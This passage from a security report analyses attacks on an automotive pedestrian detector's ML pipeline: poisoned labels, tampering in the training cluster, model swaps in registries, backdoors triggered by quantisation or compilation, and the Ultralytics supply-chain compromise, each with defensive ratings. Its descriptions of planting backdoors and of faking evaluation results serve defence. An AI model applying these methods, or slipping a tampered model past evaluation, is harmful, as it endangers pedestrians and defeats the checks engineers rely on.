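where d is the distance, h is the height, and k and c are constants fitted to the data. A smaller box makes the car seem further away. If c is close to zero, taking a fifth off the height of a box moves a car from 20 m to an apparent 25 m. With 4% of the training instances altered, the attack succeeded 96% of the time, and the average distance error on the affected cars grew from 1.67 m to 5.51 m. In the pedestrian example, a controller that judged distance this way would brake too late.

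Shahzad and colleagues also pasted a conspicuous patch onto each altered car as the trigger, so an annotator who can edit only labels could not repeat the attack exactly. They would need to use a feature already in the pictures as the trigger, as in *CIS-BA*.

The smallest share of altered labels, 0.5%, is in *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which reports an attack on a network that identifies vehicles by their noise. The attacker relabelled 48 trucks as cars, and the network then classified 95.7% of trucks as cars, while its overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Trucks made up about 3% of the data, so the attacker changed roughly one truck label in six. It is surprising that so few changes could mislead the network about nearly all trucks, and someone should repeat the experiment before anyone applies the figure to cameras. The steady accuracy is easier to explain, because misclassifying every member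 of a class that makes up 3% of the test data can lower overall accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. People carrying one kind of bag would be a much smaller class, so the largest possible drop would be smaller still.

### What a random sample misses

Random sampling is a reasonable way to estimate how many labels are wrong. It is much weaker as a search for a few labels that someone altered on purpose. Suppose an annotator has altered 0.1% of the labels, and reviewers check 1,000 at random. Each label they draw has a 0.999 chance of being untouched, so the chance of seeing no altered label is

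0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

or about 37%. To reduce it to 5%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 labels.

Even if they see one, they may not recognise it as an attack, because the same sample would contain roughly 24 to 36 accidental omissions at the rates Penquitt and colleagues found for clearly visible objects. A target of 95% accuracy allows 50 errors in 1,000, so the batch would pass.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers can sample the altered labels. If they pick boxes from the label file, they can never pick a deleted box, so they have to sample whole images and look for people without boxes. Abbaspour and colleagues' example test for complete labelling may have a similar gap. It compares the number of annotated images with the total number of images, and an image with nine of its ten pedestrians marked would presumably count as annotated.

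A random sample of 1,000 images will almost certainly include some altered by an attack as large as the one in *CIS-BA*. If 0.9% of the images are altered, the sample will contain about nine of them, and the chance that it contains none is about 0.01%. It is harder to notice that the nine have something in common.

Sampling within groups makes targeted tampering easier to detect. If an attacker alters 1,000 of a million labels, all on the 5,000 pedestrians who carry a certain bag, one in five labels in that group is false. Checking 20 random labels from the group would miss the tampering only about 1% of the time (0.8^20). But reviewers have to think of checking that group, and the label files may not record who is carrying a bag.

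Software that looks for label errors is not yet a substitute. In Penquitt and colleagues' tests on Cityscapes, the best method found 44% of the real errors, and 28% of its warnings were correct. On KITTI the figures were 62% and 57%. Earlier studies reported better results, but mostly on errors that researchers had inserted. A carmaker that tests such software by randomly deleting boxes may therefore overestimate its performance.

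### Rating a single annotator

These ratings are illustrative and assume one dishonest annotator. The annotator needs up to a month (4), enough skill to follow a published method (3), restricted information about what the labels will train (3), easy access (1) and an ordinary computer (0). The ratings add up to 11, so feasibility is high, and because the impact is again severe, the risk value is 5.

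"Easy" access must mean that the annotator can choose which images to open. In *CIS-BA*, people under umbrellas appeared in 1.5% of the images, and the attack needed more than 0.9%. An annotator who received images at random would have to label about 60% of the dataset to find enough of them. One person could hardly label that many, but someone who can search the label store could find enough with a script.

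Random assignment removes this choice, so it changes the window of opportunity from easy (1) to difficult (10). In independent double labelling, a second person labels the same image without seeing the first result, and software flags any box that only one of them drew. This changes the knowledge score because, to delete a box undetected, the annotator has to find out which images are not compared or who the second person is. A supplier should keep that information confidential (7).

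| Controls | Sum | Feasibility | Risk value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 11 | High | 5 |
| Double labelling only | 4 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 15 | Medium | 4 |
| Random assignment only | 4 + 3 + 3 + 10 + 0 = 20 | Low | 3 |
| Both | 4 + 3 + 7 + 10 + 0 = 24 | Low | 3 |

On these numbers, adding double labelling to random assignment does not change the risk value, but I would not call it a waste of money. A sum of 20 is at the edge of its band, and a supplier that let annotators swap tasks would lose most of the benefit of random assignment. Double labelling also leaves a record of disagreements, which could show that one person keeps missing the same kind of pedestrian.

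The second labeller has to be independent, though, because two people who start from the same automatic boxes may both accept the same omission. Penquitt and colleagues measured a related effect by asking annotators to name an object's class with and without a suggestion. The suggestion raised the share of answers that agreed with it by about 6 percentage points on Cityscapes, but had no such effect on KITTI. They tested suggested classes, not missing boxes, so a supplier would have to measure the effect on its own images. Two annotators who cooperate can also defeat the comparison, and the attack-potential table has no factor for accomplices.

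*Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels* (2025) lists other realistic routes to false labels, including compromised labelling tools and an employee of a data provider who can edit the label fields. Someone who changes labels in the database after the comparison avoids both controls. Someone who edits the instructions also avoids them, because both annotators then follow the same false rule and agree. If editing the instructions takes the same effort as the uncontrolled attack, that path still scores 11. Since the easiest path sets the rating, the risk value would stay at 5 however carefully the supplier assigned its images.

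To guard against tampering with the labelling manual, the carmaker could keep its own approved copy and mix images that its engineers have already labelled into the annotators' work. If someone had changed the rule on partly hidden pedestrians, annotators across the site would start to get the same test images wrong. The engineers would need to include enough partly hidden pedestrians to reveal these shared errors, and to keep the annotators from learning which images are tests.

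## Tampering inside a training cluster

An attacker who can change files in the training cluster may be able to corrupt a detector's weights without opening the dataset, so correct labels do not guarantee a sound detector.

### What an attacker can change

| Target | Its role in training | How a change leads to the missed pedestrian |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training code | Reads images and labels and adjusts the weights | The code skips the boxes around certain pedestrians as it reads the labels |
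| Configuration | Sets the length of the run, the data it uses and the penalty for each kind of error | A missed person costs less than a false alarm, so the detector reports fewer people |
| Software dependencies | Outside libraries that the training code relies on | A library alters images or weights while it does its normal job |
| Checkpoints | Saved copies of the half-trained network | Training resumes from a copy that the attacker has altered |
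| Evaluation results | Scores that decide whether a model enters the registry | A detector that misses pedestrians gets a passing score |

A change to the code bypasses the label controls. The stored label files stay correct, so an auditor who samples them finds nothing wrong. Altering a checkpoint is less reliable for the attacker because further training may weaken the change.

Changing an evaluation result can injure the pedestrian as badly as altering the model's weights, so the impact rating is again severe. Engineers rely on the score to keep bad detectors out of the cars, and some of the experiments they run in parallel produce poor ones. An attacker can raise the score of one of these without having to build a bad model. The file in the registry is exactly the one the cluster produced, so a signature or checksum on it will be valid.

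A false score is easier to expose, because anyone with the model and the test images can repeat the evaluation. But if the attacker has also changed the evaluation program or the list of test images, repeating the evaluation gives the same false score.

Two documented incidents show how people have interfered with training systems or broken into them. Neither was an attack on a vehicle.

### Sabotage of training runs at ByteDance

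In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, said it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of an AI model, according to the BBC's *TikTok owner sacks intern for sabotaging AI project*. It then sued the intern for RMB 8 million (about $1.1 million). TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reports that the company alleges the intern tampered with the project in June and July 2024 because they were dissatisfied with how it allocated resources. The intern repeatedly denied involvement.

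The alleged attack path is short. The intern worked in the company's commercialisation technology team, and so presumably had an account on its systems. Insurance Journal (2024), citing a state-owned Chinese newspaper, reports that the intern then manipulated code and made unauthorised modifications, which disrupted the team's training tasks. Cybersecurity Help's *ByteDance fires intern for allegedly sabotaging internal AI model* repeats an unconfirmed claim that the intern exploited a flaw in Hugging Face, a platform for AI development. If true, this would add a step to the path, but it would still start inside the company.

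ByteDance dismissed the intern in August, between one and three months after the first alleged change. The published dates do not show when the company first noticed.

ByteDance confirmed the interference but denied reports of more than $10 million in damage and said its commercial models were unaffected. Legal experts cited by TechNode thought the claim matched direct losses such as wasted computing power.

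An attacker who wanted cars to fail to detect pedestrians would keep the training runs looking normal. If ByteDance needed a month or more to stop someone who was disrupting its runs, a carmaker could easily take longer to notice tampering that causes no disruption.

### Intruders in exposed Ray clusters

Ray is open-source software that spreads AI work over many machines. Its interface for submitting jobs did not check who was submitting them, so anyone who could reach it over a network could run programs on the cluster. Anyscale, which maintains Ray, disputes that this is a flaw, because it intends Ray only for closed networks. Many security scanners ignore disputed flaws, according to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay attack AI workloads actively exploited in the wild*, so some users did not know they were at risk.

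In both campaigns against Ray, the attackers looked for clusters reachable from the internet and submitted a job without an account. They then took control of the machines and mined cryptocurrency on them or copied credentials from them.

The earliest trace of the first campaign dates from 5 September 2023. Oligo Security, which sells protection against such attacks, found hundreds of compromised clusters. It disclosed the campaign on 26 March 2024, according to R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign*, so some intruders may have had access for nearly seven months. MITRE's *ShadowRay* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, lists education, cryptocurrency and biopharma among the sectors hit, and records the theft of password hashes and computing power. OECD's *Critical Unpatched Ray AI Framework Vulnerability Exploited in Widespread Attacks* (2024) classes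 the campaign as an AI incident with actual harm, not just a hazard.

Oligo's researchers identified the second campaign in early November 2025 but think it may have started in September 2024. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes attackers who mined cryptocurrency, stole database credentials and used compromised clusters to find more victims. One server gave access to 240 GB of compressed source code, models and datasets. More than 230,000 Ray servers were exposed to the internet by then, but that figure includes decoys and servers that nobody had broken into.

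Oligo Security points out that the first group of intruders could have infected models during training, but neither account reports that anyone did. The incidents are therefore strong evidence that outsiders can get into training clusters and stay there, but they provide no evidence that outsiders can produce a faulty detector that passes its tests.

Mining probably made the attackers easier to find. In the second campaign, they kept processor use to about 60% and hid their graphics card use from Ray's monitoring, because heavy use would have given them away. Monitoring machine load would not reveal an intruder who edits a configuration file, because that uses almost no computing power.

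### Flaws in software dependencies

In August 2026 attackers were exploiting a different flaw in Ray. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed it on 17 August and gave federal agencies until 20 August to fix it, according to The Next Web's *CISA orders a three-day patch*. Versions before 2.52.0 did not adequately protect Ray's control interface against attacks through a web browser (Paganini, 2026, *U.S. CISA adds a Ray-Project Ray flaw*). This weakens the argument for relying on a closed network, since an engineer inside it may open a malicious web page.

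A carmaker can only update Ray if it knows where Ray is running. Field Effect's *CISA flags actively exploited Ray vulnerability* (2026) warns that Ray is hard to identify because engineers often install it as a Python package within a larger AI environment. Libraries that an attacker has altered, like the version of LiteLLM behind the Mercor incident, are hard to identify for the same reason. Such a library would run with the same permissions as the training code and could change anything that code can change.

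An inventory of a model's components, or AI bill of materials, makes the search easier. In *AI Cybersecurity in the Automotive Ecosystem*, a presentation from the testing company DEKRA, Wallace Ruiz proposes it as one measure against supply-chain tampering. Engineers could use the inventory to look up which detectors they had trained with a faulty library and decide whether to retrain them. It would not reveal a malicious change in a library that everyone still trusts.

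In an advisory, the software company GitLab recommends switching on Ray's token authentication, which makes users prove they have permission to use the cluster. This closes the route outsiders took in 2024 and 2025, but an employee with a valid token can still submit a harmful job.

### Ratings for an outsider and an insider

The ratings below are illustrative. They assume severe impact and an attacker who wants to change how the pedestrian detector behaves without making it fail evaluation.

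| Attacker | Time + expertise + knowledge + window + equipment | Feasibility | Risk value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outsider without AI tools | 17 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 34 | Very low | 2 |
| Outsider with AI tools | 4 + 3 + 7 + 4 + 0 = 18 | Medium | 4 |
| Insider | 1 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 12 | High | 5 |

To tamper with training inside a cluster that is not open to the internet, an outsider without AI tools needs up to six months, expert skill, confidential information about the training code, and moderate access to the cluster. An insider already has access, needs only the skill of a competent engineer, and can prepare the attack within a week.

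It is debatable whether the insider should get 7 points for confidential knowledge. One argument for counting them is that the factor describes how well guarded the information is, regardless of who the attacker is. Another is that confidentiality limits how many people could carry out the attack. The argument against is that the attack potential is supposed to measure effort, and an engineer who works with the training code every day needs no effort to learn how it works.

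The case against counting them looks stronger. If the carmaker reclassifies the training code from confidential to strictly confidential, the knowledge score rises from 7 to 11 and the insider's sum from 12 to 16, so feasibility drops to medium and the risk value to 4. But the attack is no harder for an insider who is still cleared to read the code.

Without the knowledge points, the insider's sum is 5, which is still high feasibility, so leaving them out affects the rating only after the carmaker adds controls. Suppose a second engineer has to approve every code change and a separate team runs the evaluation. If this makes access difficult (10 points), the sum is 1 + 3 + 7 + 10 + 0 = 21, which gives low feasibility and a risk value of 3. Without the 7 knowledge points, the sum is 14, which gives medium feasibility and a risk value of 4. A careful team would use 14, at least for engineers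 who need the information for their work.

The score for elapsed time should cover the time an attacker needs to find a way in and make the first effective change. An attack may last longer only because nobody stopped it. The alleged tampering at ByteDance went on during June and July. An analyst who counted that whole period, more than a month, would score elapsed time at 17, for a sum of 17 + 3 + 7 + 1 + 0 = 28 and very low feasibility.

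### Faster attacks with AI tools

The outsider's feasibility rises from very low to medium because AI tools cut the time score by 13 points and the expertise score by 3. If the tools reduced only the expertise needed, the total would be 31 and the rating would stay very low. If they shortened the work from six months to two, the time score would still be 17. The medium rating therefore depends on AI shortening the whole attack to a month or less.

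Evidence from late 2026 makes this plausible. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. The attackers used software in which AI agents run hacking tools, often with cheap open models. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency found that these agents work faster than people without such tools, search more exhaustively and cost little to run at scale. The attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness, but an unprotected interface that might once have gone unnoticed for years "can be found in minutes". The open job interface in Ray was one such interface.

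A week later, NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) went further. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that two AI models had solved the UK AI Security Institute's hardest hacking exercise, which had no planted flaw to find. This supports the lower expertise score, since a proficient attacker can now leave some of the expert work to a model. In 2025, Lumelsky and Elbaz had already concluded from the style of the comments and error handling that the Ray attackers were probably using code written by a language model.

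All of this evidence is about breaking into computer systems. It doesn't show that AI tools help an attacker alter a detector so that it misses certain pedestrians but still passes its tests. The ready-made toolbox in the road-sign experiment suggests that altering the detector takes only proficient skill, but nobody appears to have measured the break-in and the alteration together.

The 7 points for knowledge may be too high even for an outsider. On the compromised Ray clusters, intruders could read the application code, configuration and models. If an intruder can look up the confidential details after getting in, the sum falls from 18 to 11, which makes the attack feasibility high. If the cluster is also open to the internet, the window of opportunity scores 0 and the sum falls to 7.

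Other evidence suggests that the danger is smaller. Martin reports that the agents are noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that this may change. The attack-potential table has no factor for detection, so the noise does not affect the rating. Motive does not affect it either, so a medium rating means that the attack has become easier, not that many people want to carry it out. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but not to change their goals fundamentally, and the Ray attackers wanted money.

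Even so, carmakers should revisit old ratings. A company that usually reduces risks with a value of 3 or more could have retained the outsider's risk at 2, but would need to act at 4. The NCSC also says standard security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so the first measures can be standard ones.

### A case study of a pedestrian detector

Most published threat analyses cover only the vehicle. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also covers the pipeline. It proposes a way to build security into every stage of machine learning and tries it on a pedestrian detector. It uses STRIDE to rate the likelihood of each type of threat to each part of the pipeline. The ratings for the main parts follow, with H for high, M for medium and L for low.

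| Part of the pipeline | Spoofing | Tampering | Repudiation | Information disclosure | Denial of service | Elevation of privilege |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Source of raw images | H | H | L | L | M | L |
| Source of pretrained models | M | M | L | L | L | L |
| Transfer of images into the pipeline | H | H | L | L | H | L |
| Feature extraction | L | M | L | M | M | M |
| Automatic labelling | L | M | L | M | M | M |
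| Training | L | M | M | M | M | M |
| Deployment | L | M | M | M | H | M |
| Data stores | L | M | M | M | L | L |

Zhang and colleagues consider tampering more likely where images enter the pipeline than during training, which is at odds with the insider's high rating. Their ratings come from discussions among team roles and do not separate insiders from outsiders, which may explain the difference. They also write that deployment faces a high risk from images altered to fool the detector, but the table's only high entry for deployment is denial of service.

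They then attacked the detector in three ways, using 2,975 training images and 500 validation images of German streets. The first poisoned labels by moving a pedestrian's marked centre to another object, such as a tree or streetlight, with a probability of 10%. The other two altered the images given to the finished detector. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes all the pixels slightly in one step, in the direction that most increases the detector's error. DeepFool makes a series of small changes until the detector's answer is wrong.

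Zhang and colleagues' defences combined four techniques: mixing patches from different training images, stopping training when validation results no longer improved, including altered images in training, and transferring what one network had learned to another. The next table gives the average percentage of pedestrians missed over a range of false-alarm rates. "Mostly visible" means at least 65% visible, and "heavily hidden" means 25% to 65% visible.

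| Attack | Mostly visible, no defences | Mostly visible, with defences | Heavily hidden, no defences | Heavily hidden, with defences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.9 | 11.4 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
| Poisoned labels | 21.7 | 12.8 | 48.2 | 44.7 |
| FGSM | 35.6 | 14.9 | 61.4 | 45.2 |
| DeepFool | 38.4 | 18.1 | 56.8 | 48.3 |
| Poisoned labels and FGSM | 46.2 | 17.6 | 58.7 | 47.1 |
| Poisoned labels and DeepFool | 52.5 | 18.6 | 63.3 | 49.2 |
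| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4 | 22.8 | 75.1 | 52.1 |

Against poisoned labels, the defences cut the miss rate by 8.9 percentage points for mostly visible pedestrians but by only 3.5 points for heavily hidden ones, such as a person behind a parked car. The poisoning was also crude. It more than doubled the miss rate, from 9.9% to 21.7%, so accurate evaluation results would have revealed it. An attacker who could change the recorded rate back to 9.9% would not need a backdoor to avoid detection.

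It is unclear how much the defences reduce accuracy. With no attack, they raised the miss rate by 1.5 points in the table. In a separate test of training time, a similar defence setting raised it by about 5 points, from 11.3% to 16.35%, and the detector needed 320 passes through the training data instead of 290. A stronger setting needed 450 passes and gave a miss rate of 23.65%. A carmaker using these defences would have to accept that its detector misses more people in everyday use, in return for protection against an attack that may never happen.

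The protected detector took 47 milliseconds per image in use, compared with 39 for the unprotected one, and checking the incoming images took about 5 to 8 milliseconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 11 cm in 8 milliseconds, so the delay matters much less than the missed pedestrians. However, the measurements come from a data-centre graphics card, and a car's computer could be slower.

Zhang and colleagues did not test tampering with the cluster itself, and their training defences would do little against it because an attacker who controls the training code or its configuration can switch them off. Their security policy is more relevant because it requires a cryptographically signed record of the dataset versions, settings and training infrastructure behind each model, and approval from both a data scientist and a security engineer.

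For the pedestrian detector, that record should also identify the exact training code, every library and the checkpoint a run resumed from. The people who submit training jobs must not have access to the signing key, or one of them could sign a false record. The evaluation should run on separate machines, with a program and test images that those people cannot change.

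## Replacing a model in the registry before release

Running the evaluation on separate machines protects the test result but does not guarantee that cars receive the file that passed. Engineers still have to copy, convert and package a detector after testing it, and an attacker can substitute another file at any of these steps.

### From the test to the car

Weiß and colleagues describe most of this route. Once a model is in the registry, build software can put it into a container, a package that holds a program and everything it needs to run. In a laboratory test, the researchers packaged a YOLOv8 object detector this way and uploaded the container to a private online store, and the robot's update software fetched it from there.

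Weiß and colleagues' server software watches the stores for changes, so someone who can write to a store may be able to start an update without accessing the update server. They do not specify what the vehicle's integrity check compares the installed file with. If it uses a checksum (a short value calculated from a file's contents) from the same server as the file, an attacker who replaced the file could replace the checksum too.

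Production cars usually need a conversion step as well, to fit the network to the vehicle's chip.

| Step | What normally happens | How the shipped file can stop being the tested one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Upload | The evaluation machine sends the approved model to the registry | Someone swaps the file on the way |
| Storage | The registry keeps the model and its record | Another user overwrites the model |
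| Download | A build machine copies the model to a temporary folder | Another user of that machine edits the copy |
| Conversion | Software shrinks the weights and compiles the network for the chip | The conversion changes how the network behaves |
| Packaging | Build software adds libraries and the program that runs the detector | A library contains an attacker's code |
| Release | The server chooses a version for each car | The server sends another file under the approved name |
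| Installation | The car stores and loads the detector | The car does not check who approved it |

Conversion is the only step that should change the model. At every other step, engineers can detect a swapped model by comparing its checksum with one they recorded on the evaluation machine.

### Swaps in and around the registry

Hadad (2026), in *Pickle in the Middle*, demonstrated replacing a model during upload to Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for training and running models. Google's software first copied a customer's model to a storage bucket, and the service then read it from there. If the customer didn't choose a bucket, the software used one with a name built from the customer's project ID and region. It checked that the bucket existed, but not who owned it. Hadad created the bucket in advance from an unrelated project.

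A program in that project detected the victim's model 0.8 seconds after upload and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds. Google's service read the replacement at 2.5 seconds. The new file used pickle, a Python object format that can run code when loaded, and it sent Hadad the credentials of the service that loaded it. An attacker could instead have substituted an altered detector to make cars fail to detect pedestrians, but would have needed to know the network type and prepare the file in advance.

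The attack worked only if nobody had created the default bucket in that region. Google fixed the flaw in March and April 2026. Hadad's team saw no real attacks that used it, according to *Google Vertex AI SDK Flaw Let Attackers Hijack Model Uploads* (The Hacker News, 2026).

MLflow, an open-source program that includes a model registry, had flaws at the next two steps. NVD's *CVE-2026-2651 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes a mode in which users could overwrite each other's stored files. NVD's *CVE-2026-4137* (2026) describes temporary folders whose loose permissions could let other users of a machine alter a downloaded model before it loaded.

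A third flaw makes such swaps more dangerous. An MLflow model package names the Python module that should load it, and that module can be inside the package. According to HiddenLayer's *MLflow Vulnerability Report* (2026), MLflow imports the module without checking whether it is trustworthy, so an attacker's code runs with the permissions of whoever loads the model. An attacker could overwrite a detector in the registry, wait for an engineer to load it for conversion, and take over the conversion machine. Scanning files first helps only partly. *PickleBall* (2025) shows that scanners relying on lists of forbidden calls miss some malicious files.

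Fetching a model by name alone is also risky. For *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) registered account names that their owners had deleted from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. They uploaded their own models under the old names, and Google's and Microsoft's platforms deployed those models. A release server should therefore identify a detector by its checksum.

### Conversion for the vehicle's chip

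Training usually produces 32-bit weights. Quantisation replaces them with smaller numbers, often 8-bit integers, which save memory and time. Apart from cutting off extreme values, each weight W becomes

Ŵ = s × round(W/s)

where s is the step size. With s = 0.01, a weight of 0.237 becomes 0.24. A tool that rounded it down would produce 0.23, which is also close to the original.

*Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack in which an altered quantisation tool rounds selected weights up or down so that the small errors add up to a backdoor. On one image classifier, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy fell by only 0.8%. The attacker does not need the training data, because the tool uses the small set of sample images that engineers supply for quantisation. In a preliminary experiment, 8-bit weights gave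 the attacker less room to plant a backdoor than 4-bit weights did.

An attacker who controls training can instead plant a backdoor that stays dormant until someone quantises the network, as *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) explains. Even an uncompromised conversion tool then activates the backdoor.

Compilers, which translate a network into instructions for a particular chip, can have the same effect. They reorder calculations for speed, and because computers round intermediate results, (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) built networks that amplify these differences. Before compilation, the trigger had no effect and four detection methods found nothing. After compilation with unmodified commercial tools, the trigger worked every time, while the answers on ordinary inputs stayed the same.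 The paper also reports accidental triggers in 31 of 100 popular models, but these are less worrying because the search started from inputs on which the model's two leading answers were almost tied.

Engineers therefore need to test the converted file on the vehicle's chip, but that is not enough to find a backdoor. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) tried five detection methods on image classifiers, including one for German road signs. The detection rate was 20% at full precision and zero after 8-bit quantisation, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time. They used only one simple attack, and the detection rate was low even before quantisation. Still, it makes sense to run such detectors both before and after conversion.

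### Four malicious releases of Ultralytics

Ultralytics maintains a Python package for the YOLO family of object detectors, which includes the model in Weiß and colleagues' test. In December 2024, an attacker got malicious code into four of the package's releases on PyPI, the public index of Python packages.

The project built its releases with GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts automatically. One script ran with access to the project's secrets even when a stranger proposed a change, and it pasted the name of the stranger's branch into a command. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) describes how the attacker submitted two proposals on 4 December with commands hidden in the branch names. The script ran these commands, which let the attacker steal access tokens and plant files in a cache that later builds reused. The maintainers had fixed the flaw the same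 day a researcher reported it in August, but they reintroduced it ten days later.

| Version | Published (UTC) | Available for | Route | Inserted code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8.3.41 | 4 December, 20:51 | about 12 hours | Corrupted build | Cryptocurrency miner |
| 8.3.42 | 5 December, 12:47 | about 1 hour | Corrupted build | Cryptocurrency miner |
| 8.3.45 | 7 December, 01:41 | about 8 hours | Direct upload | Code that sent out environment variables and a list of files |
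| 8.3.46 | 7 December, 02:27 | about 7.5 hours | Direct upload | Cryptocurrency miner |

The attacker made the direct uploads with an old access token that the maintainers had not revoked, according to PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024). The two releases in between, 8.3.43 and 8.3.44, were clean.

At least one malicious version was available for about 22 hours in total. Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024), in *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, found that version 8.3.45 sent its first 100 reports from Linux machines within 43 seconds. Forty-four of these came from GitHub Actions, so automated builds had apparently installed the new version almost immediately. Environment variables often contain passwords and tokens, and a carmaker's build machine could have leaked its release credential through them. A build that accepts only listed versions with known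 checksums would not have installed the new release automatically.

Schulz and colleagues found no sign of a malicious model file. The attacker changed only Python code, so the incident is good evidence that outsiders can reach a release process, but not that they can ship a backdoored detector. The underlying weakness persists, and Trail of Bits' *We hardened zizmor's GitHub Actions static analyzer* (2026) traces the malicious LiteLLM release of March 2026 to a similar script in another project.

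### Rating a stolen release credential

The ratings below are examples for the pedestrian detector. In the first case, the attacker steals a credential that lets them publish updates, and the cars install whatever the server sends. In the second, each car checks a digital signature. The signing key is kept in secure hardware, and two people must approve each use.

| Factor | Stolen credential, no signature check | Signature with a protected key |
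| --- | --- | --- |
| Elapsed time | up to 1 month: 4 | up to 6 months: 17 |
| Expertise | expert: 6 | multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | restricted: 3 | confidential: 7 |
| Window of opportunity | moderate: 4 | difficult: 10 |
| Equipment | standard: 0 | specialised: 4 |
| Sum | 17 | 46 |
| Feasibility | Medium | Very low |
| Risk value for severe impact | 4 | 2 |

The sum of 17 may be too high. At Ultralytics, less than a day passed between the first visible experiments and the first malicious release. If an attacker were as fast at a carmaker, the time score would be 0 and the sum 13, which means high feasibility and a risk value of 5. Carmakers do not normally build releases in a public repository, so an estimate of a month may be fair, but the analyst should be able to justify it.

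The sum of 46 leaves much more room for error. Without any points for time, it would still be 29, well inside the lowest band. But the score is valid only if the controls work. Under Breier and Hou's rule on evidence, the carmaker should first test them by trying to install an unsigned detector on a test car and having one employee try to sign a file alone.

### What a signature covers

A signature cannot reveal changes made before signing. If a signing service accepts whatever is in the registry, it will also sign a replacement model. Before the service signs the file, the two approvers should compare its checksum with the one in the evaluation report for the converted detector.

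Even then, a detector poisoned during labelling or training gets a valid signature. In announcing a model-signing library, Google (2025) promises trustworthy models only if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, notes that malicious software in the SolarWinds attack went undetected for months partly because it had a valid certificate.

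The Ultralytics build system published signed records of where the project's packages came from. PyPI found that these records covered the releases from the corrupted build, because the project's normal process had produced those releases, so the records did not reveal the corruption. The versions uploaded with the old token had no such records, which made them detectable.

For the pedestrian detector, the signature check raises the attack potential sum for the stolen credential from 17 to 46. It doesn't change the earlier paths, including those of a dishonest annotator (11) and an insider in the training cluster (12). The risk value for the missed pedestrian stays at 5 because the easiest path sets the rating. The check is still worth having because without it, someone with the release credential could bypass every control on labels and training.

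Weiß and colleagues' update system can return a vehicle to an earlier release, which is useful when an update fails. But an old detector's signature remains valid after engineers discover a weakness in the detector, so cars should also refuse versions that the manufacturer has withdrawn.

### When a new version should reopen the TARA

A carmaker often cannot repeat the whole TARA each time it retrains its detector. It can decide in advance which changes require reopening the analysis and which ratings the team must then revisit.

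| Change | Example | What to revisit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New data source | Customers' cars in another country start to upload scenes | Access for outsiders and owners; the share of data each car supplies |
| New supplier | A second company labels images | Annotators' access and knowledge; the interface agreement |
| New training code | Engineers change the network design, a library or the conversion tool | Paths through the cluster and conversion; earlier backdoor tests |
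| Newly published attack | A public toolbox adds an attack on this type of detector | Time and expertise on every path that could use it |

Engineers should reopen the analysis when a relevant attack is published, even if no new model version is due, because cars on the road still run the existing version. If they only add scenes from the same cars, with the same annotators and code, they can keep the ratings after checking that the assumptions still hold. Small additions can gradually change a dataset, so a review at fixed intervals is also sensible.

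Software can do part of this check by comparing the new model's record with the previous one. An unfamiliar data source, supplier or code version would stop the release until someone reviewed the TARA. This comparison will not reveal published attacks.

### Tracing a fielded model back to its data

Suppose that cars begin to miss pedestrians who carry a certain bag. An investigator starts from the checksum of the installed detector and needs an unbroken chain of records:

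1. the update package, and the people who approved its release
2. the converted file, the conversion tool's version and settings, and the sample images used for quantisation
3. the approved model and its evaluation report
4. the training run, with its code, libraries, settings and starting checkpoint
5. the exact dataset version
6. the source of each scene, the account that labelled it and the instructions in force at the time

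Weiß and colleagues version their data and store details of each model, but they don't list the dataset version among the registry's contents. Without it, an investigator could identify the model but not the images used to train it. Google (2023) recommends SLSA, a specification for signed records of how software was built and from which inputs. OpenSSF, the open-source security foundation behind the model-signing format, is working on adding details such as training data sources and model version. Until such a format is in general use, a carmaker has to link each model to its dataset version itself.

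If a supplier discovers a dishonest annotator, the carmaker can use the same records to find every detector trained on that person's labels and every car that runs one. The records will not show which labels are malicious, so engineers could relabel the suspect images, or retrain without them and test whether the fault disappears.

### DEKRA's gaps in certifying AI components

A carmaker buying a detector might prefer an independent certificate to the supplier's own assurances. Wallace Ruiz, who works for DEKRA, a commercial product tester, asked in a talk whether a scheme called SESIP could provide one. GlobalPlatform's *Cybersecurity Vehicle Forum* (2026) places the talk in Tokyo on 26 May 2026.

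SESIP evaluates the security of a product or component at one of five levels. Forestieri and Wallace (2026) present it as a complement to ISO/SAE 21434, which mainly concerns a company's processes. A SESIP certificate would provide evidence that a component resists attack as well as the TARA requires. In another presentation, Forestieri and Wallace (2026) note that the scheme is already a European standard, EN 17927.

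Wallace Ruiz lists five gaps to close before SESIP can certify AI components:

- security requirements for AI-specific controls in operation
- assurance requirements for the AI lifecycle, retraining, adversarial testing and software dependencies
- a catalogue of attack methods against AI
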